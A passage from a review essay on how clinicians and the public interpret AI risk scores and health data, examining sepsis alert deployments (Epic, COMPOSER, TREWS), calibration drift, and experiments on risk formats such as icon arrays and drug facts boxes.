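The psychologists' trust grew partly because the AI agreed with them. One saw the weakness in this and added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". The psychologists had not seen any figures on the AI's accuracy, so their trust could not reflect how often it was right.

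Nurses and planners had more difficulty with the staffing forecasts that Rollwagen and colleagues tested. Only five of the 44 comments about the uncertainty display or its explanation were positive. One participant asked how the forecast differed from its uncertainty.

### Trust in AI for sicker patients

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care units and emergency departments. For stable ward patients, 75% said they would somewhat or strongly trust AI recommendations, compared with 47% for deteriorating ward patients, 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care, and 44% for emergency patients without a diagnosis.

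Ward dashboards are meant to identify deteriorating patients, so they would matter most in the situations where fewer than half of these clinicians (47%) trusted AI. The survey cannot show whether that is too low, because its questions were about AI in general, and clinicians should trust a model even less if it predicts deterioration badly.

Darla and colleagues suggest, as an idea to test, that hospitals start using AI with less seriously ill patients, where clinicians trust it most, and extend it to sicker ones later. But in their interviews, five prescribers, including doctors, who discussed a patient with septic shock were sceptical of AI for routine early steps, such as the first fluids, and more open to it for harder decisions later. Five people are too few to settle the matter, but clinicians may find AI least useful in the cases where they trust it most.

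The percentages are also hard to generalize because the respondents volunteered, nobody knows how many others saw the invitation, and only 22 of the 57 had used AI in clinical practice. Several of the researchers also work on the trial that supplied the mock alerts for the interviews.

### Wanting explanations and benefiting from them

All 57 respondents in the Emory survey rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding an AI's output increases their trust. In the interviews, clinicians said they wanted reasons so they could check the AI's advice, an approach one emergency doctor called "trust, but verify".

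Experiments support the first part of this account better than the second. Explanations increased clinicians' trust in a model that predicted deterioration. But in the JAMA trial, heat maps did little to protect clinicians from a biased AI, even though they highlighted plainly irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

Interviews cannot show whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong predictions, because a clinician can accurately say that she wants an explanation, and why, without knowing whether it would help her do so.

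The display clinicians first prefer in an interview may not be the one that best helps them consider uncertainty. Harrigan and colleagues showed five clinicians three hand-drawn displays of cardiac arrest risk. All five initially preferred a line surrounded by a cloud of error, because it showed "what the value is and what the error is". But when they discussed how it would affect their plans for a patient, they talked mainly about the risk and not the error. With a less popular sketch, which used size to emphasise the more certain parts of the curve, all five discussed how the risk and the error were related. They distrusted a third sketch, which used fading colour to show uncertainty, because it looked like a faulty monitor.

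Clinicians use the word "transparency" for different things, so the heat map result does not discredit every request for it. One Emory nurse said she would trust AI more if she could see who had entered the original information. She was asking for an evidence trace, which none of the heat maps provided.

### Advice on what to do

Developers tend to offer clinicians more technical information than clinicians want. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance measures, while the clinicians cared more about how to use an output and what to do next.

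The researchers originally assumed that more and better information would lead to safer use. They now criticise that assumption as a "deficit model", in which people hesitate about a technology because they lack knowledge. They think trust also depends on whether the tool is relevant to the clinician's work and whether the hospital supports its use.

Some clinicians want technical detail. Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, interviewed 20 doctors in Singapore who had used an AI that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. One wanted to know its sensitivity, its specificity and the standard its developers had compared it with. Another said that being briefed on its high sensitivity reassured her when the AI called an X-ray normal. These comments are compatible with the Dutch findings if clinicians need performance figures when deciding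 whether to adopt a tool and practical guidance when seeing a patient.

The Singapore doctors also complained that the AI flagged too many X-rays as abnormal. This was partly because the clinic had deliberately lowered the AI's cut-off from 0.15 to 0.10 to miss fewer abnormalities. A doctor who knew this could treat a "normal" result as fairly strong reassurance and an "abnormal" result as a reason to look again.

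Guidance can also be too directive. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), clinicians who treat severely injured patients were open to AI support but felt a tension between clear advice and room for their own judgement. On a ward dashboard, "call the critical care team" is quicker to read than "20%", but it doesn't show the risk threshold behind the advice. A nurse who knows that a patient would gain unusually little from intensive care could weigh that more easily against a 20% risk than against an instruction.

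### A few seconds for each patient

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, came closest to a ward dashboard. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a prototype that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead and lists three reasons. The participants made these requests, among others:

| Request | Participants who raised it (of 14) |
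|---|---|
| Timely data they could act on, such as trends in vital signs | 10 |
| The patient's history and other conditions | 9 |
| Simple, concise and optional explanations | 7 |
| How certain the prediction is, and whether it could be biased | 6 |
| Clear graphics with little text, readable at a glance | 5 |

One doctor asked for "shades of confidence", perhaps with confidence intervals. Another worried that a display that was slow to read would distract from the patient. The numbers don't measure how many clinicians held each view, because the interviews were open-ended and someone who did not mention uncertainty may still have wanted to see it. The same person could also have asked for both more detail and less text.

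Clinicians most often asked for trends, which are not one of the three additions that designers usually propose. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, a review of 21 interview-based and similar case studies, also found that clinicians valued trends, along with being able to explore a treatment's possible effects. Screen space is limited, so an uncertainty interval may take room from a trend graph that clinicians want more.

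Rahman and colleagues also showed participants two sets of reasons for the same alert, produced by different methods. Participants were not much troubled when the reasons differed, provided the prediction was right. The prediction was right in both scenarios, but a nurse reading an alert on a real ward does not yet know whether it is. Conflicting reasons might then be a useful warning, but the study cannot show whether clinicians would treat them as a warning.

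Clinicians in other settings described the same shortage of time. The Emory respondents gave "nondisruptive to workflow" the highest average rating of six features, 4.47 out of 5, compared with 4.14 for clear recommendations. Mingels and colleagues invited 26 clinicians to an interview, and eight declined because they had no time, so the busiest clinicians may be missing from the results. In Singapore, a doctor who sees more than 40 patients a day said that only about two need a chest X-ray, so faster results made little difference.

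If a nurse on a ward with 28 patients takes five seconds to read each score, reading them all takes a little over two minutes. If each score comes with an interval, a trend, reasons and a note about missing data, and all of that takes 30 seconds to read, reading them all takes 14 minutes.

Clinicians often suggest showing the detail only after a click. Darla and colleagues showed 11 clinicians a short alert and a longer one with reasons and a link to the research. Seven chose the longer one. Two wanted a brief message with a link, and a nurse described her ideal as "a short version, and then click to see the studies". The surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* similarly considered a number more practical during an operation and a map of the AI's certainty more useful for training afterwards. Some wanted to switch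 between them.

This saves time, but it leaves clinicians to decide which scores to check more closely. One of the Danish psychologists said they would probably look only at the plot and click further if the case was not clear-cut. A wrong prediction with a narrow plot would look clear-cut, so the psychologist would have no reason to open the details that might expose the mistake.

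## What deployed risk systems show

In a vignette study, clinicians look at the AI because researchers have asked them to. The study can show whether they overrule it, but not whether they would look at it on a busy night or what would happen to the patient afterwards. On a ward, clinicians may never open the AI. The hospital's record system can log whether they do, how quickly they respond, which reply they choose, when the patient gets the first antibiotic and whether the patient survives.

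Researchers who study deployed systems give up control over what changes. Suppose a hospital introduces a risk score in January, together with a list of reasons for each score, training for nurses and a button for messaging the doctor. If fewer patients die that spring, the cause could be any of these or a mild flu season. To isolate the effect of the list, the hospital would have to show clinicians the same alert with and without it, for similar patients in the same months.

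Deaths would be a poor measure for such a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to 9%, the hospital would need about 13,500 patients in each group. A test that measured the time to treatment, or the share of false alarms that staff dismiss, would probably need far fewer patients.

Much of the evidence from deployed systems concerns sepsis, an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives, so a few hours' warning could matter.

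### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose electronic health record many US hospitals use, released a proprietary sepsis model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, and independent researchers then tested it on their own patients. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in one such validation, the model flagged 33% of the patients who had sepsis (its sensitivity), and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its positive predictive value). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the area under the curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across several validations.

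Part of the problem was that the model counted antibiotics among its predictors, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the share of high-risk patients the model identified fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. But it also states that the model missed two-thirds of cases, so these figures are probably areas under the curve rather than shares of patients. If so, the model did little better than chance at the stage when a warning would have been most useful.

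Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had retrained it locally. The old version ran silently on the same patients, which allowed a direct comparison.

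The new version performed better at every site, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. To compare the sites, the researchers chose the alert threshold for each that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Area under the curve | Threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Readings above the threshold that preceded sepsis |
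|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 13% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 14% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 24% |

The last column gives a rough test of calibration. If a score of 37 meant a 37% risk of sepsis during the stay, sepsis should have followed at least 37% of the readings at or above 37. At Emory it followed 14%. The figure is below the threshold at all four sites, though only slightly at Michigan. Epic may not have intended the score as a percentage, and Wong and colleagues write only that it reflects a patient's risk. But a nurse who sees "37" on a scale from 0 to 100 could easily read it as a percentage, which would lead her to overestimate the risk.

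False alarms also remain common. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. For each reading that correctly warned of sepsis within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 readings above the threshold. Counted over the whole stay, the figure is four to eight. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would prevent many interruptions, but it would not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

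On Epic's advice, the hospitals also disregarded the new version's scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count was available. At Michigan, 30% of visits with sepsis met the sepsis criteria in that first hour without a blood count, so those patients could not have had a usable warning. Wong and colleagues left them out of the accuracy figures, which therefore describe only the patients the model could help. The study did not examine whether the alerts improved survival.

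### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, withholds predictions more selectively. It uses conformal prediction to compare each patient with those in its training data (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*). If the patient is too unlike them, perhaps because someone has mistyped a value or a result is missing, the model labels the case indeterminate.

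*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports what happened after two of a university's emergency departments began using such a model in December 2022. Every hour, the model calculated each patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. If the risk crossed a threshold, a nurse who opened the patient's chart saw an alert listing the main reasons for the prediction. The nurse could reply that they suspected no infection, that treatment was already in progress, or that they would notify a doctor immediately.

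The researchers compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before COMPOSER's launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. Mortality after the launch was 9.5%. Their statistical model predicted that it would have been 11.4% without COMPOSER, a difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 deaths.

Much of that difference comes from the prediction. Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points come from the model's estimate that mortality would otherwise have risen. A rise is plausible, because the five months ran from December to April and sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter. But the result depends on how well the researchers adjusted for season, Covid-19 and other changes, and the study had no comparison department without COMPOSER over the same months.

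Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, which mainly serves poorer patients. Care improved at both hospitals. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments and tests was 53.4%, compared with a predicted 48.4%. This supports the idea that the alert changed what staff did, although the hospital had also surveyed and trained its nurses, given them regular feedback and added a way to message doctors from the alert. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that the launch may simply have made staff more aware of sepsis.

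The nurses' replies to the alert may mainly identify patients whose infection was obvious and whom doctors would have treated quickly anyway. When nurses said they would notify a doctor, patients received antibiotics about 20 hours sooner than when nurses closed the alert without replying, after adjustment for age, illness and other factors. But antibiotics also came about 19 hours sooner when nurses replied that treatment was already in progress, and in those cases the alert can hardly have started the treatment.

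The study also cannot show what effect the indeterminate label had. The alert appeared only when a score crossed the threshold, so the nurse apparently saw nothing for an indeterminate case. Clinicians in the respiratory failure experiment missed treatments even when they saw a message that the AI was abstaining, and the absence of an alert is even easier to mistake for reassurance. Researchers would have to follow the indeterminate patients separately to find out whether nurses made this mistake. The study cannot show the effect of the list of reasons either, because every alert included it.

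### Fewer dismissed alerts after a language model joined COMPOSER

In August 2024, the same emergency departments added a language model that reads clinical notes when COMPOSER is uncertain. This differs from abstaining because the software gathers more evidence before it decides. According to the conference abstract *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), the share of alerts to which staff replied "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%. The median wait for antibiotics was 112 minutes, compared with 140 before, a difference that was not statistically significant.

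The abstract presents the fall in dismissals as a sign that the tool had become more useful, but the share of alerts dismissed would also fall if staff had simply become more willing to accept them. By the abstract's counts, alerts also rose from about 127 a month (2,539 over the 20 months before the change) to about 247 a month (1,978 over the eight months after it). At those rates, staff would have dismissed about 32 to 38 alerts a month before the change and 44 to 54 after it, so they may have faced more false alarms even though they dismissed a smaller share. The counts need some caution because the earlier study reported 235 alerts a month during its first five months.

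### TREWS and the doctor's verdict

AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* attributes the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) to Johns Hopkins and the company Bayesian Health. After a TREWS alert, a clinician opens a page in the patient's record and enters an evaluation that confirms or dismisses sepsis. At one hospital, the developers changed the system in response to clinicians' comments so that it waited for a sign of organ damage before sending an alert.

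*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a system that screened 469,419 patient visits for sepsis at five hospitals over two years and sent 31,591 alerts. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. The system's sensitivity was 82%.

These figures show unusually high attention to TREWS alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system using Epic's model acknowledged only 13% of alerts in 2023. The commentary attributes much of the contrast to TREWS's developers working closely with nurses and intensive care doctors from the start, but cautions that the two systems also differ in their data, definitions, setting and institutional support.

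The best-known result for TREWS is that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. It comes from a study by Adams and colleagues of more than 590,000 patient visits, which *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* summarises. Every patient in that comparison had an alert, so the result shows that a prompt response was associated with lower mortality but does not show what would have happened without TREWS.

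Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, but how quickly a doctor responds can also depend on things that the record does not capture well. A doctor may confirm sepsis quickly because the ward is quiet, or because the patient has a fever and an obviously infected wound. Such patients might survive more often with or without an alert. But doctors may also respond fastest to patients who look most unwell, which would make the benefit seem smaller than it is.

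Randomisation avoids this problem. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviews 11 studies, three of which measured effects on care or patients. One of the three was a trial at a single centre in Thailand that randomised groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or usual care. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, about eight percentage points more than without it. This is better evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but the trial still tested the alert as a whole, not the way it presents the risk.

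A broader analysis had similar results. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with sepsis alerts (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%), but no clear difference in intensive care admissions.

### What the logs reveal about reliance

A high response rate does not show that clinicians rely on alerts appropriately. Nurses closed only 5.9% of COMPOSER's alerts without replying, but choosing a reply takes one click and does not prove that the nurse read the reasons given for the alert. Those reasons appeared in the alert, so the log of replies cannot show which nurses considered them. The use of a source link is easier to study because software can record each time someone opens it.

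Even a complete record of clicks wouldn't show whether the alerts were correct. Earlier work found that COMPOSER had a positive predictive value of 20% at its alert threshold. If that held in the live departments, about 80 of every 100 alerts were false. Nurses replied to about 55 of every 100 alerts that they would notify a doctor, so at least 35 of those 55 would have been false alarms. That would mean nurses were leaving doctors to catch many of the AI's mistakes, though this is not necessarily over-reliance, because a message takes little time and missed sepsis can be fatal.

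TREWS offers the best opportunity to measure clinicians' reliance on alerts for real patients, because its log explicitly records their decisions to confirm or dismiss them. Researchers could count how often clinicians dismissed alerts for patients who had sepsis and how often they confirmed sepsis in patients who did not have it. The overall confirmation rate of 38% does not separate these errors from correct decisions.

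They would also have to decide whether the clinicians or the researchers' retrospective definition of sepsis was right when the two disagreed. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in roughly 10,700 of the evaluated alerts. Under the retrospective definition, 9,805 patients had sepsis, and at a sensitivity of 82% the system would have flagged about 8,000 of them. Unless many patients had several confirmed alerts, clinicians confirmed sepsis in at least 2,600 patients who did not meet the definition. Some of those confirmations may have been over-reliance, and others may have been correct diagnoses that the definition missed.

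RAIR and RSR are harder to measure because they require the clinician's judgement before the alert. A hospital could obtain it by asking a small random sample of staff for their own estimate before they see the alert. The live studies measured attention, speed and survival without collecting such estimates, so readers have had to infer from those measures whether clinicians rejected wrong alerts more readily than right ones.

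### Use that fell during a shift

Clinicians who have to open a tool themselves may stop doing so. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, which uses several language models to advise emergency doctors. Over four weeks, the study followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with the tool and one without. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

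Use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study period. The odds that a doctor would open it also fell by 28% with each hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for half of her patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 21% of patients four hours later.

Yesil attributes the decline in use to tiredness. This plausibly explains the hourly decline, although later hours may also bring more crowding and handovers. It is a poor explanation for the decline over weeks, since doctors start each shift afresh. Over that time, the novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which cases the tool helped with. They remained much more likely to open it when they needed a radiology consultation, so they were still choosing when to use it.

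SHAKED gives advice in text rather than a risk score, but the finding is relevant to any dashboard that puts its intervals or source links behind a click. Clinicians often say in interviews that they prefer this arrangement because it saves time. If they click less as the shift goes on, they will read fewer of these details late in the shift, when they are tired and may be most likely to accept a wrong score. A test of links run only in the morning would not detect this decline.

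### Where a complex score adds something

Improving the display can also do little for a score that barely changes care. *Complex models, marginal benefits* used records of 2.16 million admissions to 15 Danish hospitals to compare how well a machine-learning model and the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) predicted death within 24 hours. NEWS adds up points for abnormal vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate.

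The model discriminated better, with an area under the curve of 0.932 compared with 0.902, but its largest advantage in net benefit was equivalent to correctly identifying 1.8 more deaths per 10,000 patients. Both can be true because very few ward patients die within a day, and ranking patients more accurately changes no decisions when they are all far below the threshold.

The average covers groups with very different results. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) reports figures from the later version in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The model's advantage was 0.9 per 10,000 among patients with a NEWS of 4 or less, and 78.1 per 10,000, or about one patient in 128, among those with a NEWS of 7 or more.

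Yesil's title claims more than the evidence supports, because no clinician in this study saw the model's predictions and nobody knows whether they would have helped. The comparison suggests testing intervals and source links first among patients who are already visibly ill, because their scores are more likely to lie near a threshold for action.

A more complex model isn't always more accurate. Inside Precision Medicine describes a comparison of six scores over nearly 363,000 ward stays in the Yale New Haven Health System. Only one AI score, eCART, predicted deterioration better than NEWS. Epic's widely available Deterioration Index was among the worst.

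### Drift and local recalibration

A score that is well calibrated in one hospital can mislead staff in another because the disease is more or less common there. In the Epic validation, 7.1% of visits in Oregon involved sepsis, compared with 2.2% at MetroHealth. Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated in Oregon, and that patients with sepsis look the same in both places, as do patients without it. At every score, the odds of sepsis at MetroHealth would be about 0.29 times the odds in Oregon, so a patient with a score of 20% would have a risk of about 7%.

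MetroHealth could correct this by subtracting 1.22 from the log-odds of every score. It could instead raise its alert threshold, which would restore the balance between missed cases and false alarms but leave the wrong percentage on the screen. Wong and colleagues could not say how much retraining Epic's model helped, because all four systems in the validation had retrained it before using it.

The same problem can develop within one hospital as its patients, laboratory methods or treatments change. To detect such drift, the San Diego team tracks the typical value of every input, which could reveal changes such as a laboratory switching units. Every two weeks, the team also checks COMPOSER's sensitivity and positive predictive value, and it has a plan to retrain the model if they fall too far. Boussina and colleagues report that retraining had not yet been necessary.

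These checks depend only on which patients the software flags, so they suit an alert better than a displayed percentage. A hospital that shows clinicians a risk such as "20%" also needs to check the score's calibration.

Recalibration becomes harder once staff act on the score. Suppose 100 ward patients have a score of 20%, and 20 of them would need intensive care if nobody intervened. Staff respond to the score by treating patients early, which keeps eight of the 20 out of intensive care, so the hospital observes a rate of 12%. If it recalibrates the score to 12%, similar patients will fall below the ward's 15% threshold, staff will stop treating them early, and 20 in every 100 will need intensive care again.

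Sepsis alerts can also distort the figures in the opposite direction, making the model look more accurate. The definition of sepsis in the Epic validation requires a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. Some false alarms could then be recorded as sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived. This is reassuring, but the new version had replaced another sepsis alert, so they could not compare it with a hospital that had none.

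## What has been shown about health reports for the public

Research on health information for the public has tested presentation directly, unlike the studies of live sepsis alerts. Hundreds of experiments have given people the same numbers in different formats.

A consumer health report gives people without medical training information about their own health or a treatment they are considering. In an invented example, a 58-year-old man receives four in one month. His hospital's patient portal, a website where he can see his records, lists a liver test result of 80 beside a normal range that ends at 40. A home genetic test reports a variant linked to cancer. An online calculator estimates his ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke at 12%. An AI assistant summarises his records in plain language.

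Researchers usually test such reports on volunteers who imagine that a made-up result is their own. They test comprehension by checking whether the volunteers can find a number, remember it or calculate with it. They also ask how urgent the result seems, how much it worries the volunteers, and what they would do about it. Reducing worry or urgency is an improvement only if the result did not warrant that reaction. If the man's liver test had been 800, a report that kept him calm would have misled him about how serious it was.

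### Grading the evidence

Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025) report in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* that this literature has grown so large that a 2021 international review covered only selected topics. For their own project, Making Numbers Meaningful, they searched for experiments published up to 2020 and found 316 articles on communicating health probabilities to lay people.

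Two of its reviews deal with single probabilities, such as one person's risk of a disease. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) covers how well people find, remember and calculate with a number. *Part 2* (2025), by the same team, covers how large the risk seems to people, how they feel about it, what they intend to do, and whether they trust the information.

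Two experts scored the credibility of each finding from 1 to 10, and the team then graded groups of similar findings. Strong evidence requires at least two credible findings that largely agree, while weak evidence can rest on one. The grade measures the team's confidence in a conclusion, not the size of an effect, and some of the graded conclusions are that a format makes no difference.

### One risk in three formats

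The man's calculator could express his 12% risk as a percentage, as a frequency, or as an icon array, which is a grid of symbols with one for each person:

```
● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ●
● ● ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
```

| Format | Easier to see | Harder to see |
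|---|---|---|
| "12%" | Whether the risk is above or below another percentage | Which group of people the figure describes |
| "12 out of 100 people like you" | That the figure describes a group | How it compares with a rate out of 1,000 |
| Icon array | The 88 people who stay well | The exact number, unless the report also prints it |

Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that people perceive a risk as equally likely whether it is given as a percentage or a frequency. Experiments on which format is easier to find or remember contradict each other.

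Icon arrays tend to make a risk look smaller than a number does, probably because the unaffected people fill most of the picture. The reviewers grade this evidence as strong, which seems generous because seven of the 12 findings showed lower perceived risk or concern and five showed no difference. Under the project's rules, such a small majority would normally count as moderate evidence. Showing only the affected people has the opposite effect, since 12 symbols alone look like a larger risk than the words "12 in 100". Adding the full array to a report that already gives the frequency changes neither how likely the outcome seems nor how much it worries people.

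In two credible experiments, people remembered a risk better when it was shown as an array of human figures rather than abstract blocks. But experiments have had conflicting results on whether adding a full array to a number helps people remember the number or answer questions about it.

A fourth format, "about 1 in 8", has a more consistent effect. In 16 of 22 findings, people who saw a risk as "1 in X" thought it more likely or more worrying than people who saw a percentage or a rate out of 100 or 1,000. Two of three further findings suggest that it also has more influence on what they intend to do. These experiments compared people's perceptions with each other and not with a correct answer, so they do not show whether "1 in 8" makes the man overestimate his risk or "12%" makes him underestimate it.

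### When natural frequencies help

Advice to designers often goes further than this evidence. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, an article on reporting fracture risk, states that people consistently understand natural frequencies ("X out of 100 people like you") more easily than percentages. Ancker and colleagues use "natural frequency" more narrowly, for a series of counts from one group of people that lets a reader work out what a test result means. They argue that this narrower definition helps explain why studies of frequencies seem to contradict each other.

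Suppose 2% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of them but also gives a positive result to 5% of people without it. Few readers could say how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. The same facts can be given as natural frequencies, which are counts of people. Of 1,000 people, 20 have the disease, and 18 of them test positive. Of the 980 without it, 49 test positive. The reader can now see that 18 of the 67 people who test positive, or about 27%, have the disease.

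A 2017 meta-analysis found that 24% of people solved such problems with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities, according to *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats*. Natural frequencies helped a lot, but about three-quarters of people still got the wrong answer with them. This benefit doesn't apply to the man's heart risk, because the calculator has already combined the information and he only has to read a single number.

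### Words, decimals and heart age

Some reports replace numbers with words. The European Commission's scheme for drug leaflets, for example, calls a side effect "common" if it affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people, but readers take the word to mean a higher probability. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, found this overestimation in a review of ten trials, and Ancker and colleagues grade the evidence on the Commission's terms as strong. Words also influenced people's intentions more than numbers did in eight of ten findings. A leaflet that uses words instead of numbers may therefore put people off a drug they would have accepted if they had seen the figures.

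Extra decimal places in a risk estimate seem to do harm. In a large experiment by Witteman and colleagues, more digits made a risk harder to remember and made it seem larger, and people had less trust in percentages with two or more decimals. This evidence is weak, but only because it comes from one study. Printing "11.87%" also implies a precision that few risk models have.

Some heart calculators give a "heart age" instead of a probability, so a man might see a heart age of 66. Bonner and colleagues found that this made the risk seem larger and that people remembered it better two weeks later, but their version also stated the difference from the person's real age. Soureti and colleagues found no effect on perceived risk or intentions. Calculators also use different methods to work out heart age, so a man who tried two of them could get two different ages.

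### Laboratory results on a number line

Patient portals usually show a laboratory result in a table, beside a standard range. Patients can see whether their result is outside the range, but not whether the distance matters. Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues (2018) tested a remedy with US adults from an internet panel in *Effect of Harm Anchors in Visual Displays of Test Results*. The systematic review *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Laboratory Test Results* reports that the study had 1,618 participants.

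The participants imagined that they were looking at their own results in a portal. Each saw three tests, first with a value that the researchers considered slightly outside the standard range and then with a more extreme one:

| Test | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Platelets (blood clotting) | 135 × 10⁹/L | 25 × 10⁹/L |
| Alanine aminotransferase (liver) | 80 U/L | 360 U/L |
| Creatinine (kidneys) | 2.2 mg/dL | 3.4 mg/dL |

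Every result appeared as a point on a horizontal line. One design marked only the standard range and the ends of the line, another added coloured blocks with labels such as "borderline high", and a third used a colour gradient. Some participants also saw a harm anchor, a mark showing roughly where a result becomes a cause for concern.

The review *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* reports that people shown the harm anchor found near-normal results less urgent and were less inclined to contact a doctor or go to hospital about them, but responded no differently to extreme values. A designer would want this selective effect rather than a general drop in urgency. An earlier paper from the same study found that number lines had an advantage over tables even without the anchor, because people who saw tables were more likely to judge the mildly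 abnormal liver and kidney results urgent.

It is harder to say whether less urgency was right for each result. A creatinine level of 2.2 mg/dL is well above the upper limit laboratories typically use, which is about 1.2 or 1.3. A patient whose level has been 2.2 for years may have no reason to hurry, but one whose level was 1.0 last month should call a doctor today, and a line that shows a single result looks the same for both.

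The standard range may also be the wrong comparison. A person with diabetes can have a blood sugar result above the standard range but exactly where the doctor wants it. Scherer and colleagues found that people judged urgency more accurately when they saw only the goal range than when they saw both the goal and standard ranges. The review of patient experiences found that people sometimes misjudged how serious a result was even when it was shown with graphics.

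Nearly all of this evidence comes from imagined results. Of the studies in *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Laboratory Test Results*, 16 used hypothetical results and only two used any real ones. A mark on a line may reassure a patient with a real abnormal result less than it reassures a paid volunteer imagining one.

### The drug facts box

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin designed the drug facts box, a one-page table that gives numbers for a drug's benefits and harms side by side. The box for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, includes the finding that its two main trials, analysed together, showed no meaningful difference from placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning, as well as the rate of brain swelling and bleeding. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, which Woloshin co-wrote, reports that in randomised trials, people given drug facts boxes understood more and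 made better-informed choices than people given standard drug information.

Standard drug information often leaves out the numbers, so part of that benefit may come from the content rather than the table. Brick and colleagues separated the effects of content and format in *Risk communication in tables versus text*. They published their plan in advance and randomly assigned people to a fact box or a text with the same content, for one preventive and one therapeutic treatment. Participants could see the summary while they answered the comprehension questions.

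Ancker and colleagues report that the box made it easier to find specific risks and benefits. It did not improve memory, but people remembered so little in either format that a real difference would have been hard to detect. The reviewers rate the advantage of tables over text as weak across the three findings, because one team found it in one study but not in a similar one. In one experiment, adding instructions on how to read the table made readers worse at finding numbers in it.

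German guideline writers were even more cautious. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* reports that they could include only two small trials of fact boxes, both favourable, and made no clear recommendation. The evidence therefore supports giving people the numbers more strongly than it supports any particular table.

### Home genetic reports

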